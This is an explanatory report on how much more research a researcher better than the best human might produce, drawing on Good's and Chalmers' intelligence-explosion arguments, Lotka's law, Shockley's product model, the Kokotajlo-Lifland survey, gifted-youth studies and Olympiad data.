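# Returns to AI researcher quality above the human maximum

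## What would it mean for a researcher to be better than the best human?

Returns to researcher quality are the extra research a better researcher produces with the same time, equipment and headcount. Researchers who study scientific productivity examine these returns among humans. AI forecasters took up the topic because AI systems may come to do AI research, and could exceed the human maximum, which is the level of the best living human researcher in a field.

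Suppose two AI systems work as researchers at the same company. They think equally fast, each runs as a single copy, and each has the same computers for a year. The first is as good as the best human in machine learning, and the second is far better. After the year, the second might have achieved several times as much as the first. It might instead have achieved only 10% more, because both spent most of the year waiting for the same training runs to finish, or no more at all, because the first had already found the best possible solution.

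### Quality, speed and copies

Researcher quality here means how much a researcher achieves with a given amount of time and resources, apart from speed of thought and number of copies. A researcher who thinks fifty times as fast as a human does a year of the same kind of reasoning in about a week. A thousand copies of a researcher can follow a thousand lines of thought at once, but they all have the same habits and blind spots. A better researcher makes a conjecture that the faster researcher and the copies would have missed, or settles with one experiment a question that would have taken them five.

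The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stipulates that a gain in speed with no other relevant change does not count as a gain in intelligence. He treats growth in the number of artificial researchers, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, as a separate matter. In practice, quality and speed are harder to separate. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, observes that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster mind would score higher on them. A fast researcher can also use the time saved to check and discard bad ideas, which may look to colleagues like better judgement. One rough test is to give the weaker researcher more time. If the gap closes, much of it was due to speed.

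Discussions of automated research often change the speed, number and quality of researchers all at once. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an imaginary company with fifty times the usual working time, fifty times the usual staff, and only world-class researchers and engineers. This company represents an AI company with 200,000 copies of an AI researcher who equals the best human and thinks fifty times as fast. The post's best guess, based on intuition, is that the imaginary company would make progress around 20 times as fast as a normal one. This estimate combines 2,500 times the working hours with better staff, so it doesn't show how much the better staff contributed. The imaginary company also has no one above the human maximum.

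Much of the argument about quality concerns research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing budget in the opening case pays for 100 experiments a year. Five of the first researcher's experiments lead to a useful improvement, while the second researcher chooses better and gets 20, four times as many on the same machines. More copies of the first researcher would not match this unless they also chose better, because the budget would still pay for only 100 experiments. But a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so choosing better among equally valuable experiments could never yield more than 20 times the first researcher's output. Any further gain would have to come from ideas that lead to larger improvements or from cheaper experiments.

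### Ability has no natural unit

So far this report has used "far better" without a measure. Unlike "twice as heavy", "twice as smart" means nothing until someone chooses a scale, because ability lacks the unit and true zero that weight has. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique of the idea of runaway machine intelligence, says that any such hypothesis must first specify a quantity that grows. It chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents, but naming that quantity does not give it a unit.

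People commonly measure ability on three kinds of scale. The first is rank, a person's place in the order from worst to best. The second is the standard deviation (SD), a unit of distance from the average of a group. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 1 person in 740 is more than 3 SD above the average. The third is output, on which a researcher who produces twice as much is twice as able. The table below shows the same facts on all three scales. The rarities and percentiles follow from the bell curve, but the outputs are invented, assuming that output doubles with each SD.

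| SD above average | Rarity: one person in | Percentile | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 84 | 2 |
| 2 | 44 | 97.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 740 | 99.87 | 8 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 99.997 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 99.99997 | 32 |

If we measure ability in SD, returns increase, with the first step up adding 1 unit of output and the fifth adding 16. If we measure it by rarity, returns diminish steeply, because the first doubling of output takes a person about three times as rare and the last takes one about 110 times as rare. Percentiles rank people in the same order as rarity but show increasing returns, since the move from 3 to 4 SD covers little more than a tenth of a percentile point and adds 8 units. If we measure ability by output itself, the relation is a straight line by definition.

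All the scales except output also work poorly above the human maximum. Rank can't distinguish an AI system that is barely better than every human from one that is vastly better, because both come first. SD has no upper limit, but if ability is normally distributed, the most able of eight billion people should be roughly 6.3 SD above the average. A 10 SD researcher would be one person in about 10²³. No population that large exists, so "10 SD" describes an extension of the bell curve rather than anyone's measured place on it.

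Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with intuition. That rules out perverse scales, but it does not settle the choice between SD and output, which both seem natural but disagree in the table. People also formed their intuitions about ability by comparing humans with one another, so those intuitions are little help above the human maximum.

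Comparing researchers also requires specifying how to measure their output. Suppose one researcher's work halves the computing that a given AI model needs, and another's cuts it to an eighth. The second researcher did four times as much by the factor saved (8 against 2), three times as much by the number of halvings (3 against 1), and 1.75 times as much by the share of computing saved (87.5% against 50%). Halvings suit questions about the pace of progress because successive improvements multiply.

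A statement such as "each SD doubles output" is still a claim about the world that could turn out to be false, provided that someone measures ability and output separately. Comparing the two researchers in the opening case requires only a measure of output. Finding the shape of the ability–output curve, which relates a researcher's ability to the research they produce, does require a scale of ability, and so, above all, does extending that curve beyond the best human.

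### Proportional, log-linear and diminishing returns

Returns are proportional if output rises by the same ratio as ability, so that doubling ability doubles output. This definition requires an ability scale with a true zero. A scale measured in standard deviations (SD) doesn't have one, because its zero is the average person, so a researcher at 4 SD is not "twice as able" as one at 2 SD in any useful sense.

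Claims about SD therefore usually assume log-linear returns instead, meaning that each added SD of ability multiplies output by the same factor. If an average researcher produces Y₀ and the factor is m, a researcher s standard deviations above the average produces Y₀ × mˢ. The table uses m = 2. These returns are called log-linear because the logarithm of output plotted against SD is a straight line. Differences in m compound with each SD. At 5 SD above the average, a factor of 1.2 gives about 2.5 times the average output, and a factor of 2 gives 32 times.

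Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of an input adds less output than the one before, so the term is incomplete without the input and the scale. A shrinking multiplier does not necessarily mean diminishing returns. If successive standard deviations (SDs) of researcher quality multiply output by 2, then 1.8, then 1.7, output rises from 1 to 2 to 3.6 to 6.1. Returns are not log-linear, because the multiplier is falling, but each SD still adds more output than the last.

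Chalmers defines two ways that one capacity can track another. Let G measure one capacity, such as programming ability, and let H measure another that people care about. G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever one system exceeds another in G, the ratio of their H values is at least as large as the ratio of their G values, so that returns are proportional or better. G *loosely tracks* H if a high enough G will take H past any given level, however slowly. If H grows logarithmically with G, then G tracks H loosely but not strictly. If H levels off below some ceiling, because there is a best possible result no matter who works on the problem, then G does not track H in either sense.

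### From Good's machine to the proportionality thesis

The best-known setting for this question comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, finds the same mechanism in a 1959 work by Good. Good wrongly expected the machine by 2000, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. A more serious gap is that his premises imply that a machine better than humans at design can make a better machine than humans can, but not how much better.

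Chalmers restated the argument to make the gap explicit. He writes AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The first AI+ system, AI₁, exceeds the intelligence of its maker, AI₀, by an amount δ. Each system AIₙ then makes a successor, AIₙ₊₁, that surpasses it by at least δ. If the chain continues long enough, it reaches AI++.

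The argument depends on the step from AIₙ to AIₙ₊₁. Chalmers supports this step with two claims that are true by definition and one substantive claim, that if a system is significantly more intelligent than its maker, it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker could create. This claim relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence, or gains of some particular sort, "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems." Without the thesis, the step is unsupported and the induction stops, because an AI+ system could exist and still be unable to make anything much better than itself.

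Chalmers names three ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. He illustrates diminishing returns with a 10% gain in intelligence that yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21%, so the explosion would end almost as soon as it started. The AI researcher Toby Walsh raised a similar objection, and Yampolskiy replied that diminishing gains can still add up without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 … does. That is mathematically correct, but growth without a limit can still be too slow to matter. Gains that shrink in that pattern from 10% (to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) would need roughly 620 generations to double intelligence, whereas a steady 10% would need eight.

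Chalmers supports the thesis by pointing to differences between humans. He thinks the gap between Alan Turing and an average person is small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it compares a trained mathematician with people who mostly never tried, and it stays within the human range. His better defence is that the thesis has to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. At 10% growth per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

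The thesis also concerns what a system has the *capacity* to design, and Chalmers treats a shortage of resources mainly as an outside obstacle to using that capacity. The thesis could therefore be true even if the second researcher in the opening case, with a fixed stock of computers and a single year, hardly outdid the first. Output under those limits is more useful for predicting the pace of AI progress. If it rises steeply with researcher quality, a company that trains a better AI researcher gets faster progress from the computers it already owns. If it barely rises, the company must rely on running its AI researchers faster or running more copies, which soon uses up the available experiments. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky frames the question as one of returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more of it. Whether such reinvestment speeds up or peters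 out also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

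## How much more do the best human researchers produce than ordinary ones?

A small minority of researchers produce a large share of published research. *The European research elite* (2025) finds that the most productive 10% of academics in 11 European countries produce half of the output. That means they produce, on average, nine times as much per person as the other 90%. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) also finds that output in Polish science is highly concentrated, and that this concentration has been stable over time. These figures measure how unequal output is, but they don't identify the cause.

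### Lotka's law

The statistician Alfred Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, counted the entries under each author's name in two reference works. One was an index to chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916, from which he took the 6,891 authors whose names began with A or B. The other was a table of outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900, with 1,325 names. In both, the number of authors fell roughly with the square of the number of contributions. The general form, now known as Lotka's law, is

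y = C / xᵃ

where y is the share of authors with x contributions, C is the share with exactly one, and a is an exponent that varies between fields. If a = 2, the shares add up to 100% only when C is 6/π², or about 61%. Authors with two papers are then a quarter as common as authors with one, and authors with ten are a hundredth as common. Lotka's best fits were 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists.

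| Contributions | Inverse-square law (a = 2) | Chemists | Physicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The fit is good, but it is least informative about the most productive people, because Lotka fitted the chemists' exponent only to authors with up to 30 papers. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, criticise him for excluding so much of the productive end of the data. In Lotka's table, 71 chemists, about 1% of the total, had more than 30 papers each. Together they wrote 3,823 of the 22,939 papers, almost as many as the 3,991 chemists who wrote one each.

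Even so, 71 chemists with more than 30 papers is only about half the 140 or so that an inverse-square law predicts. The real curve must eventually fall faster than the law predicts, because under a strict inverse-square law the average number of papers per author is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Lotka's law is therefore a poor guide to how much more the best researchers produce than the rest, and a worse one to what researchers better than any human might produce. Lotka also warned that one can infer little or nothing about the cause of such a curve from its shape.

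### Shockley's product of skills

The physicist William Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some staff at large laboratories published at least fifty times as fast as others. He contrasted this with simpler activities, such as running a mile or speaking, in which people's speeds differ far less. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reports that more than a third of the staff at these government, company and university laboratories typically published nothing over four years, while a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers.

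Shockley found that the logarithm of the publication rate followed a bell curve, which makes the rate itself *lognormal*. If ability alone determined a researcher's place on this curve, returns to ability would be log-linear within the human range.

He explained the shape by treating output as a product of several skills. To publish a paper, a researcher must find a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with revisions. If F₁ to F₈ measure a researcher's strength in each of these, then

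output = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄ × F₅ × F₆ × F₇ × F₈

If a researcher's output is the product of eight factors, someone who is 50% better than a colleague on every factor produces 1.5⁸, or about 26 times as much, even though no single difference is remarkable. This model also accounts for the lognormal distribution of output, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve.

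Five of the eight factors, however, concern finishing and publishing work rather than making discoveries. A researcher who is 50% better only at the other three, which are finding problems, working on them and recognising results, has an advantage of 1.5³, or about 3.4. The remaining factor of 7.6 comes from publishing more papers. Some of that is valuable, since nobody can build on a result that is never shared, but an AI company that uses its researchers' results internally would gain little from their persistence through peer review.

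Output could also be lognormal without skills multiplying. If luck raised or lowered each researcher's output by some percentage every year, and these changes persisted, output would eventually be roughly lognormal even if all the researchers started out equally able. And if the eight skills were stages of work that each took time, a researcher 50% faster at every stage would finish 1.5 times as many papers, not the 26 times that multiplying the skills would give. Shockley's model fits his data, but the gain from being better at everything depends heavily on its assumption that the factors multiply.

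### Better at everything, or at everything but one

If we accept the product model, it has strong implications for a researcher above the human maximum. The table compares such a researcher with the best human, who scores 1 on every factor.

| Seven of the factors | The eighth factor | Output relative to the best human |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 25.6 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 17.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
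| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

If this researcher only matches the best human on one of the eight factors, it produces a third less but is still far ahead. If it falls to about 6% of the human level on that factor, the weakness cancels its advantage on the other seven. An AI system that wrote, coded and analysed data better than anyone, but could hardly tell a good problem from a bad one, might therefore produce no more than a good human scientist. Human colleagues could supply the missing skill, but only at human speed.

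If output is the product of eight factors, an AI system could also exceed the best human researcher without being superhuman at any single skill. If one person in six has a given advantage on each factor, and the factors are independent, about one person in 1.7 million has the advantage on all eight. The best living researcher therefore probably falls short of the best human at several of the skills. Suppose this researcher equals the best human on four factors and is two-thirds as good on the other four. An AI system that matched the best human on each of the eight would then produce 1.5⁴, or about five, times as much as this researcher.

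Some factors have little room to grow, however. A researcher who already recognises 80% of worthwhile results can improve at this by at most a quarter, while finding better problems has no such obvious limit. A researcher far above the human maximum would have to get most of the gain from the few factors that can keep rising. Eight equal improvements therefore describe differences between humans better than differences between humans and a much better machine.

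### A survey inside AI companies

Shockley's data come from laboratories of the 1950s, and leading AI companies keep much of their research private. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) therefore surveyed eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. For experiment selection alone, which Kokotajlo and Lifland treat as research taste, it was 3.25 times.

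If the components multiply, everything else, including coding, accounts for a factor of about 1.9. Based on these answers, taste explains more of the difference between researchers than engineering skill does. This split is only approximate, because the median answer about the whole need not equal the product of the median answers about its parts.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times before they saw the answers, so the survey moved their estimate upward. The survey is still weak evidence. The respondents were eight friends of the two forecasters, not a random sample of the industry, and may share their views about how AI research works. The published wording of the question is a paraphrase that does not define "as good as". Above all, the respondents were imagining a company that nobody has observed. They had to guess whether a staff made up entirely of excellent researchers would lose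 more output by competing for the same computers than it would gain by having no weaker colleagues to hold it up.

The comparison also starts from a high baseline, because the median researcher at a leading AI company has already passed a demanding selection. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this researcher's taste is at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, as good as that of the median AI researcher worldwide. Multiplying by the survey's ratio of 3.25 would put the best researcher at such a company at roughly 10 to 33 times the worldwide median, but that range combines a tiny survey with a guess. In December 2025 the forecasters added a note that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The survey matters mainly because they used its numbers to project progress beyond the human maximum.

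### Larger samples and better measures

Publication databases cover far more AI researchers than a survey of eight, but publication counts are a less direct measure of progress inside a company. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) fits Lotka's law to the AI literature with an exponent of 2.84. With that exponent, 81% of authors have one paper and about 0.1% have ten, compared with 0.6% who have ten under Lotka's original inverse-square law. Highly productive authors are therefore rarer in AI than in Lotka's samples, but this may only mean that AI has many newcomers and occasional contributors.

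*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. In all five subfields it covers, the median is around 10, and only a few researchers reach 50. An h-index of 10 requires at least 100 citations and an h-index of 50 requires at least 2,500, so a fivefold difference in h-index means a 25-fold difference in the minimum number of citations. The h-index never falls over a career, which gives older researchers an advantage unrelated to quality.

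*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) comes closer to measuring researcher quality, because it estimates how much researchers produce after adjusting for their inputs. Even after this adjustment, the estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten between researchers. The paper notes that a 1968 study, which observed programmers directly, found differences of about the same size in how fast they completed coding tasks. Shockley's factor of fifty is much larger, but he compared extremes and did not adjust for inputs. A weakness of the 2025 estimates is that they rely on researchers' beliefs about their own productivity.

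These studies disagree about how output is distributed among the most productive researchers. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, productivity follows a power law, of which Lotka's law is an example, among both the top 20% and the top 1% of researchers. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) finds that a lognormal describes publication counts best overall, although a generalised Pareto distribution, which can have a power-law tail, fits better in one comparison. The two distributions are hard to tell apart in ordinary samples but diverge at the extreme. Under a power law, the number of researchers who reach a given level of output falls by the same factor each time that level doubles, whereas under a lognormal the factor grows with each doubling.

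### Luck, credit and resources

Some of the measured gap would exist even if all researchers were identical. Suppose that 1,000 equally able researchers publish an average of three papers each over four years, with the timing left to chance. About 50 of them would publish nothing, and one would probably publish ten or more. This kind of chance could not produce Shockley's fiftyfold range, but anyone who picks top performers by their past output will pick some who were lucky.

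The way papers are credited widens the gap further. The most productive chemist in Lotka's sample, Emil Abderhalden, had 346 papers in ten years, while the next had 114. Lotka credited joint papers to the senior author, and he cautioned that the highest figures were not the work of one person alone. The publication list of a professor with twenty assistants measures the output of the group, though the professor may also be an excellent researcher.

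Resources have a similar effect. An early success brings grants, students and equipment, which make the next success more likely, so two researchers of equal quality can end up with very different records. New tools can also make their records differ. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that scientists who use AI in their research publish about three times as many papers as those who do not. The tools may not have caused the whole difference, since better scientists may have adopted them first. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) warns that if these tools make papers easier to produce, paper counts may no longer be comparable between users and non-users.

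Paper counts can also understate differences, because a minor paper counts as much as a breakthrough. *Top performers and top journals* found that top performers in Poland stand out most in their share of papers in the highest-ranked journals. Lotka's physics table, which listed only outstanding contributions, was about as unequal as his chemistry index. So the gap remains after filtering for quality, though the filtering introduces judgements of reputation.

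Data on output alone can't show how much output rises with ability, because output also depends on luck, credit and resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one SD of output is a factor of 3, and that ability and the logarithm of output have a correlation of 0.5. Researchers 3 SD above average in *output* then produce 27 times the typical amount, while researchers 3 SD above average in *ability* typically produce only 3¹·⁵, or about 5 times the typical amount. Finding the real correlation requires measuring ability separately, preferably before a research career begins, as psychologists have done with tests of mathematical ability in childhood.

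## Does output keep rising with ability at the human extreme?

Psychologists can measure ability separately from output by testing people when they are young and tracking what they later achieve. They have used this method to examine the *threshold hypothesis*, which holds that ability matters for achievement up to some level and not beyond it. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised a version in *Outliers* (2008), with the threshold at an IQ of about 120, which roughly one person in eleven exceeds. If the hypothesis held for research, most scientists would already be past the threshold, and greater ability alone would give a superhuman researcher no advantage over them.

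In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) reject the hypothesis and blame its popularity on badly designed studies. They argue that a fair study needs an ability test hard enough to separate the top 1% from one another, a large sample, several outcomes that are rare or not capped at a low level, and enough time for careers to develop.

A large sample is needed because ability varies so little among the most able people. Suppose that ability and the logarithm of output have a correlation of 0.4 across the whole population, with no threshold above which ability stops mattering. Within the top 1%, ability varies only about a third as much as it does in the population, while luck, motivation and opportunity vary just as much. The correlation within this group is then about 0.13. A researcher would need more than 400 people from the group to detect it reliably, and one who had 50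 would probably conclude that ability had stopped mattering.

### The precocious youth studies

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) is an American project that identifies able children by giving them the SAT, a college entrance exam, by the age of 13. The exam is far too hard for most children that age, so it separates the very able from the extremely able. Lubinski and Benbow describe an analysis in which the project divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by SAT score. Over 25 years later, the top quarter had done much better than the bottom quarter on outcomes including doctorates, publications, patents and high incomes.

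*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) tested whether higher scorers produced more only because they stayed longer in education. It grouped 1,586 participants from the top 1% by their highest degree. Among holders of bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with their childhood SAT mathematics score. If ability stopped mattering above some threshold below the top 1%, those shares would not have risen with the score.

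Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, looked further up the scale, at 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. They used surveys, web searches and publication databases to find out what the group had accomplished by about age 38. Lubinski and Benbow compared the results with those of 259 people Duke University had selected by the same standard.

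| Outcome | US base rate | SMPY group (320) | Duke group (259) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, including medicine and law | about 2% | 44% | 37% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | under 1% in science | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | about 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a college or university | not given | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | not given | 7.5% | 4.3% |

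These rates are far above normal, but we can't learn much about a threshold by comparing them with the general population's, because the threshold could lie anywhere in between. Doctorates allow a better comparison, since Kell and colleagues also report a rate of about 23% for the top 1%. The doctorate rate rises about elevenfold from the whole population to the top 1%, then roughly doubles from there to the top 1 in 10,000. The second increase is smaller partly because the average difference in ability is smaller, about 1.3 SD against 2.7, and partly because a rate that cannot exceed 100% has to flatten eventually. This comparison also measures qualifications rather than research results.

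Most of these measures record only whether someone has produced anything, but the size of the returns depends on how much they produce. The counts that Kell and colleagues give vary widely. Fifteen people had published in the physical sciences, with a median of 4 papers and a range from 1 to 33. Three people accounted for nearly 44% of the group's 687 software contributions. Differences in ability could explain part of this variation, but the SAT's maximum score was too low to show them. The 21 people who later earned degrees in physics and astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics at age 13.

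Choice of career also has a large effect. Vanderbilt University's *SAT accurate predictor of future creativity and success for bright kids* (2006) compares people who scored very high on the SAT at 13 with former graduate students in mathematics and science. Among the former graduate students, 32.1% of the men and 20.9% of the women held a patent, against 17.8% and 4.3% of the early high scorers. The graduate students had already chosen technical work, whereas many of the high scorers had gone into law, medicine or business. Graduate study in these fields therefore predicted patents better than a very high score at 13 did.

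### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, offers a finer measure of ability within a single field. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule compared the scores of the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 with their later work in mathematics. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations.

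The standard deviation of the scores was 11 points, so a contestant who scored one standard deviation above another would have about 1.3 times the publications and 1.6 times the citations. A contestant with a perfect score of 42 would have about twice the publications and three times the citations of one with the average score of 16. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. If ability stopped mattering above a threshold that most contestants had passed, points on the hardest problems should have been the weakest predictor.

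These multipliers do not apply directly to ability in the general population. The true effect of one SD there may be larger, because one SD among Olympiad contestants is probably a much narrower band of ability and because luck in a short exam weakens the measured relation between scores and publications. But the calculation includes all contestants, and only about 22% of them earned a doctorate in mathematics. Part of the rise in publications therefore comes from high scorers becoming mathematicians more often, rather than publishing more as mathematicians.

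Agarwal and Gaule also compared people with doctorates in mathematics. The 145 gold medallists in this group published more and received more citations, on average, than the 9,049 graduates of the ten top-ranked departments. The gap was widest for the highest honours. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as these graduates to win the Fields Medal, which goes to at most four mathematicians every four years.

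A group can be fifty times as likely to win a rare prize even if its typical output is only a few times higher. If a prize requires output at the 4 SD level of a bell curve, a group whose average is 1 SD higher than everyone else's is about 43 times as likely to win it. If the prize requires only 3 SD, a fiftyfold advantage takes a shift of about 1.5 SD. If one SD of output is a factor of 3, as in the earlier invented example, the typical gold medallist would produce 3 to 5 times as much as the typical graduate of a top department. The fiftyfold figure is also based on very few people, since only about nine contestants (0.2%) won the prize.

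Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that contest problems differ from research problems. A contestant knows that a solution exists, has only hours to find it, and works without colleagues or a library. The essay *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* quotes the number theorist Goro Shimura, who thought serious students would lose nothing by ignoring the Olympiad. Training also affects scores. In a randomised trial of an advanced mathematics course, Gaule estimated that students who engaged fully with it gained 0.66 SD in learning. Olympiad scores therefore measure both ability and preparation. Agarwal and Gaule accept this, defining talent as problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whatever its origin.

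Opportunity mattered about as much as the score. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. On either measure, the gap equals the effect of roughly 13 Olympiad points, which is more than one SD.

### Terman, Roe and Cox

Supporters of the threshold hypothesis often cite a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in the 1920s. He selected about 1,500 Californian schoolchildren, most with IQs of 140 or more, and followed them for life. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys his team tested and rejected, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, later did. Shockley is the physicist who modelled output as a product of skills.

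Terman's group was too small to test whether ability matters at this level. Suppose one American child in a million from that generation would win a Nobel Prize in science, which is about the right order of magnitude. Even if every future laureate had come from the top 1% of ability, only one child in 10,000 at that level would have won. A group of 1,500 would then contain 0.15 laureates on average, so the most likely number is zero whether or not ability matters.

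The two rejected boys show that a single childhood test can miss people who go on to do extraordinary research. Terman's test relied heavily on verbal questions, which may have put future physicists at a disadvantage. Lubinski and Benbow report that among 563 SMPY participants, mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of creative work they later did, and adding a test of spatial ability raised this to 18%.

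The successes of Terman's subjects are as hard to interpret as their lack of prizes. The subjects came from homes about 1 SD above the norm in socioeconomic status, according to *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2023). The Templeton Foundation's *Gifts That Keep on Giving* reports that Terman also wrote letters of recommendation for many of them, and that this compromised his data on their later achievements.

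Around 1950, the psychologist Anne Roe started from achievement instead and gave difficult tests to 64 eminent American scientists. Her rough conversions to IQ put the median at 166 for verbal ability, 154 for mathematical ability and 137 for spatial ability, with the lowest scores in the 120s. Most of these scientists were far above Gladwell's threshold, though a few were close to it on at least one test. Roe had no comparable group of ordinary scientists, so her results cannot show whether ability separates eminent scientists from ordinary ones. If average physicists had scored just as high, her figures would reflect only the ability needed to become a physicist.

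In 1926 Catharine Cox, a student of Terman's, published estimates of the childhood IQs of about 300 historical figures, based on biographies. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.25 with eminence, and of about 0.16 after she allowed for the quality of the records. We would expect a weak correlation in such a highly selected group even if ability mattered a great deal. Her method was also partly circular, because biographers take more interest in the childhoods of people who later became famous, and recorded feats raised the estimates. Michael Faraday, whose early years left few records, initially received an estimate of only 105. Cox's figures are therefore poor evidence for or against a threshold.

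### Why the ablest researcher is rarely the most productive

Roe and Cox selected people who had already succeeded, and such a group will usually contain few of the most able people, even if ability helps at every level. Suppose again that ability and the logarithm of output have a correlation of 0.4 and both follow a bell curve. People 4 SD above the mean in ability would then, on average, be only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 SD above the mean in log output.

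Only about one in 230 people at 4 SD in ability would reach 4 SD in output. People at 2 SD in ability are 18 times less likely to reach that output, but there are about 400 times as many of them. Among people who reach it, those around 2 SD in ability would therefore outnumber those around 4 SD by more than 20 to 1. In a field of 1,000 researchers, the most able researcher would also be the most productive only about one time in 40.

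Kell and colleagues recount Francis Galton's finding that the student who came first in Cambridge University's old mathematics examination tended to do more than twice as well as the student who came second. In 1854 Edward Routh came first and James Clerk Maxwell second. Routh became a distinguished applied mathematician and the most successful examination coach of his time, while Maxwell produced the theory of electromagnetism.

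The correlation of 0.4 is assumed here, and the true figure for research is uncertain. It also applies to humans, who differ in health, motivation, schooling and luck as well as in ability. An AI company could remove many of these differences by giving a more capable system the same computers, instructions and working hours as a weaker one. The correlation describes how well ability predicts a person's output, but the company needs to know how much output would change if it raised ability and held everything else fixed.

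### Von Neumann, Ramanujan, Tao and Sidis

The lives of extremely able people give some idea of what limits their output. John von Neumann (1903–1957) did founding work in game theory and the mathematics of quantum mechanics, and helped develop the modern computer. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who knew many of the best scientists of the century, thought that von Neumann had the quickest mind among them but that Einstein's understanding was deeper and more original.

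An episode in 1930 supports the distinction. Von Neumann had spent years trying to prove that mathematics is free of contradictions. Then Kurt Gödel announced that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Within about two months, von Neumann worked out a major consequence, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, but Gödel already had this result. Von Neumann worked very quickly once he had the central idea, but Gödel found that idea. Von Neumann surpassed nearly all his peers in range, though in any one field a few of them did work of similar importance. He also spent much of his later life on government work and died at 53.

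Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) had little formal training and worked for years in India with few books and no expert colleagues. His notebooks and papers contain several thousand results. G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who brought him to England, estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India rediscovered known results. According to the mathematician Paul Erdős, Hardy once rated mathematicians for natural talent and gave himself 25 and Ramanujan 100. Yet Hardy published more than 300 papers and Ramanujan 37. These counts understate Ramanujan's contribution, because mathematicians are still developing his ideas. But his isolation and his death at 32 limited it.

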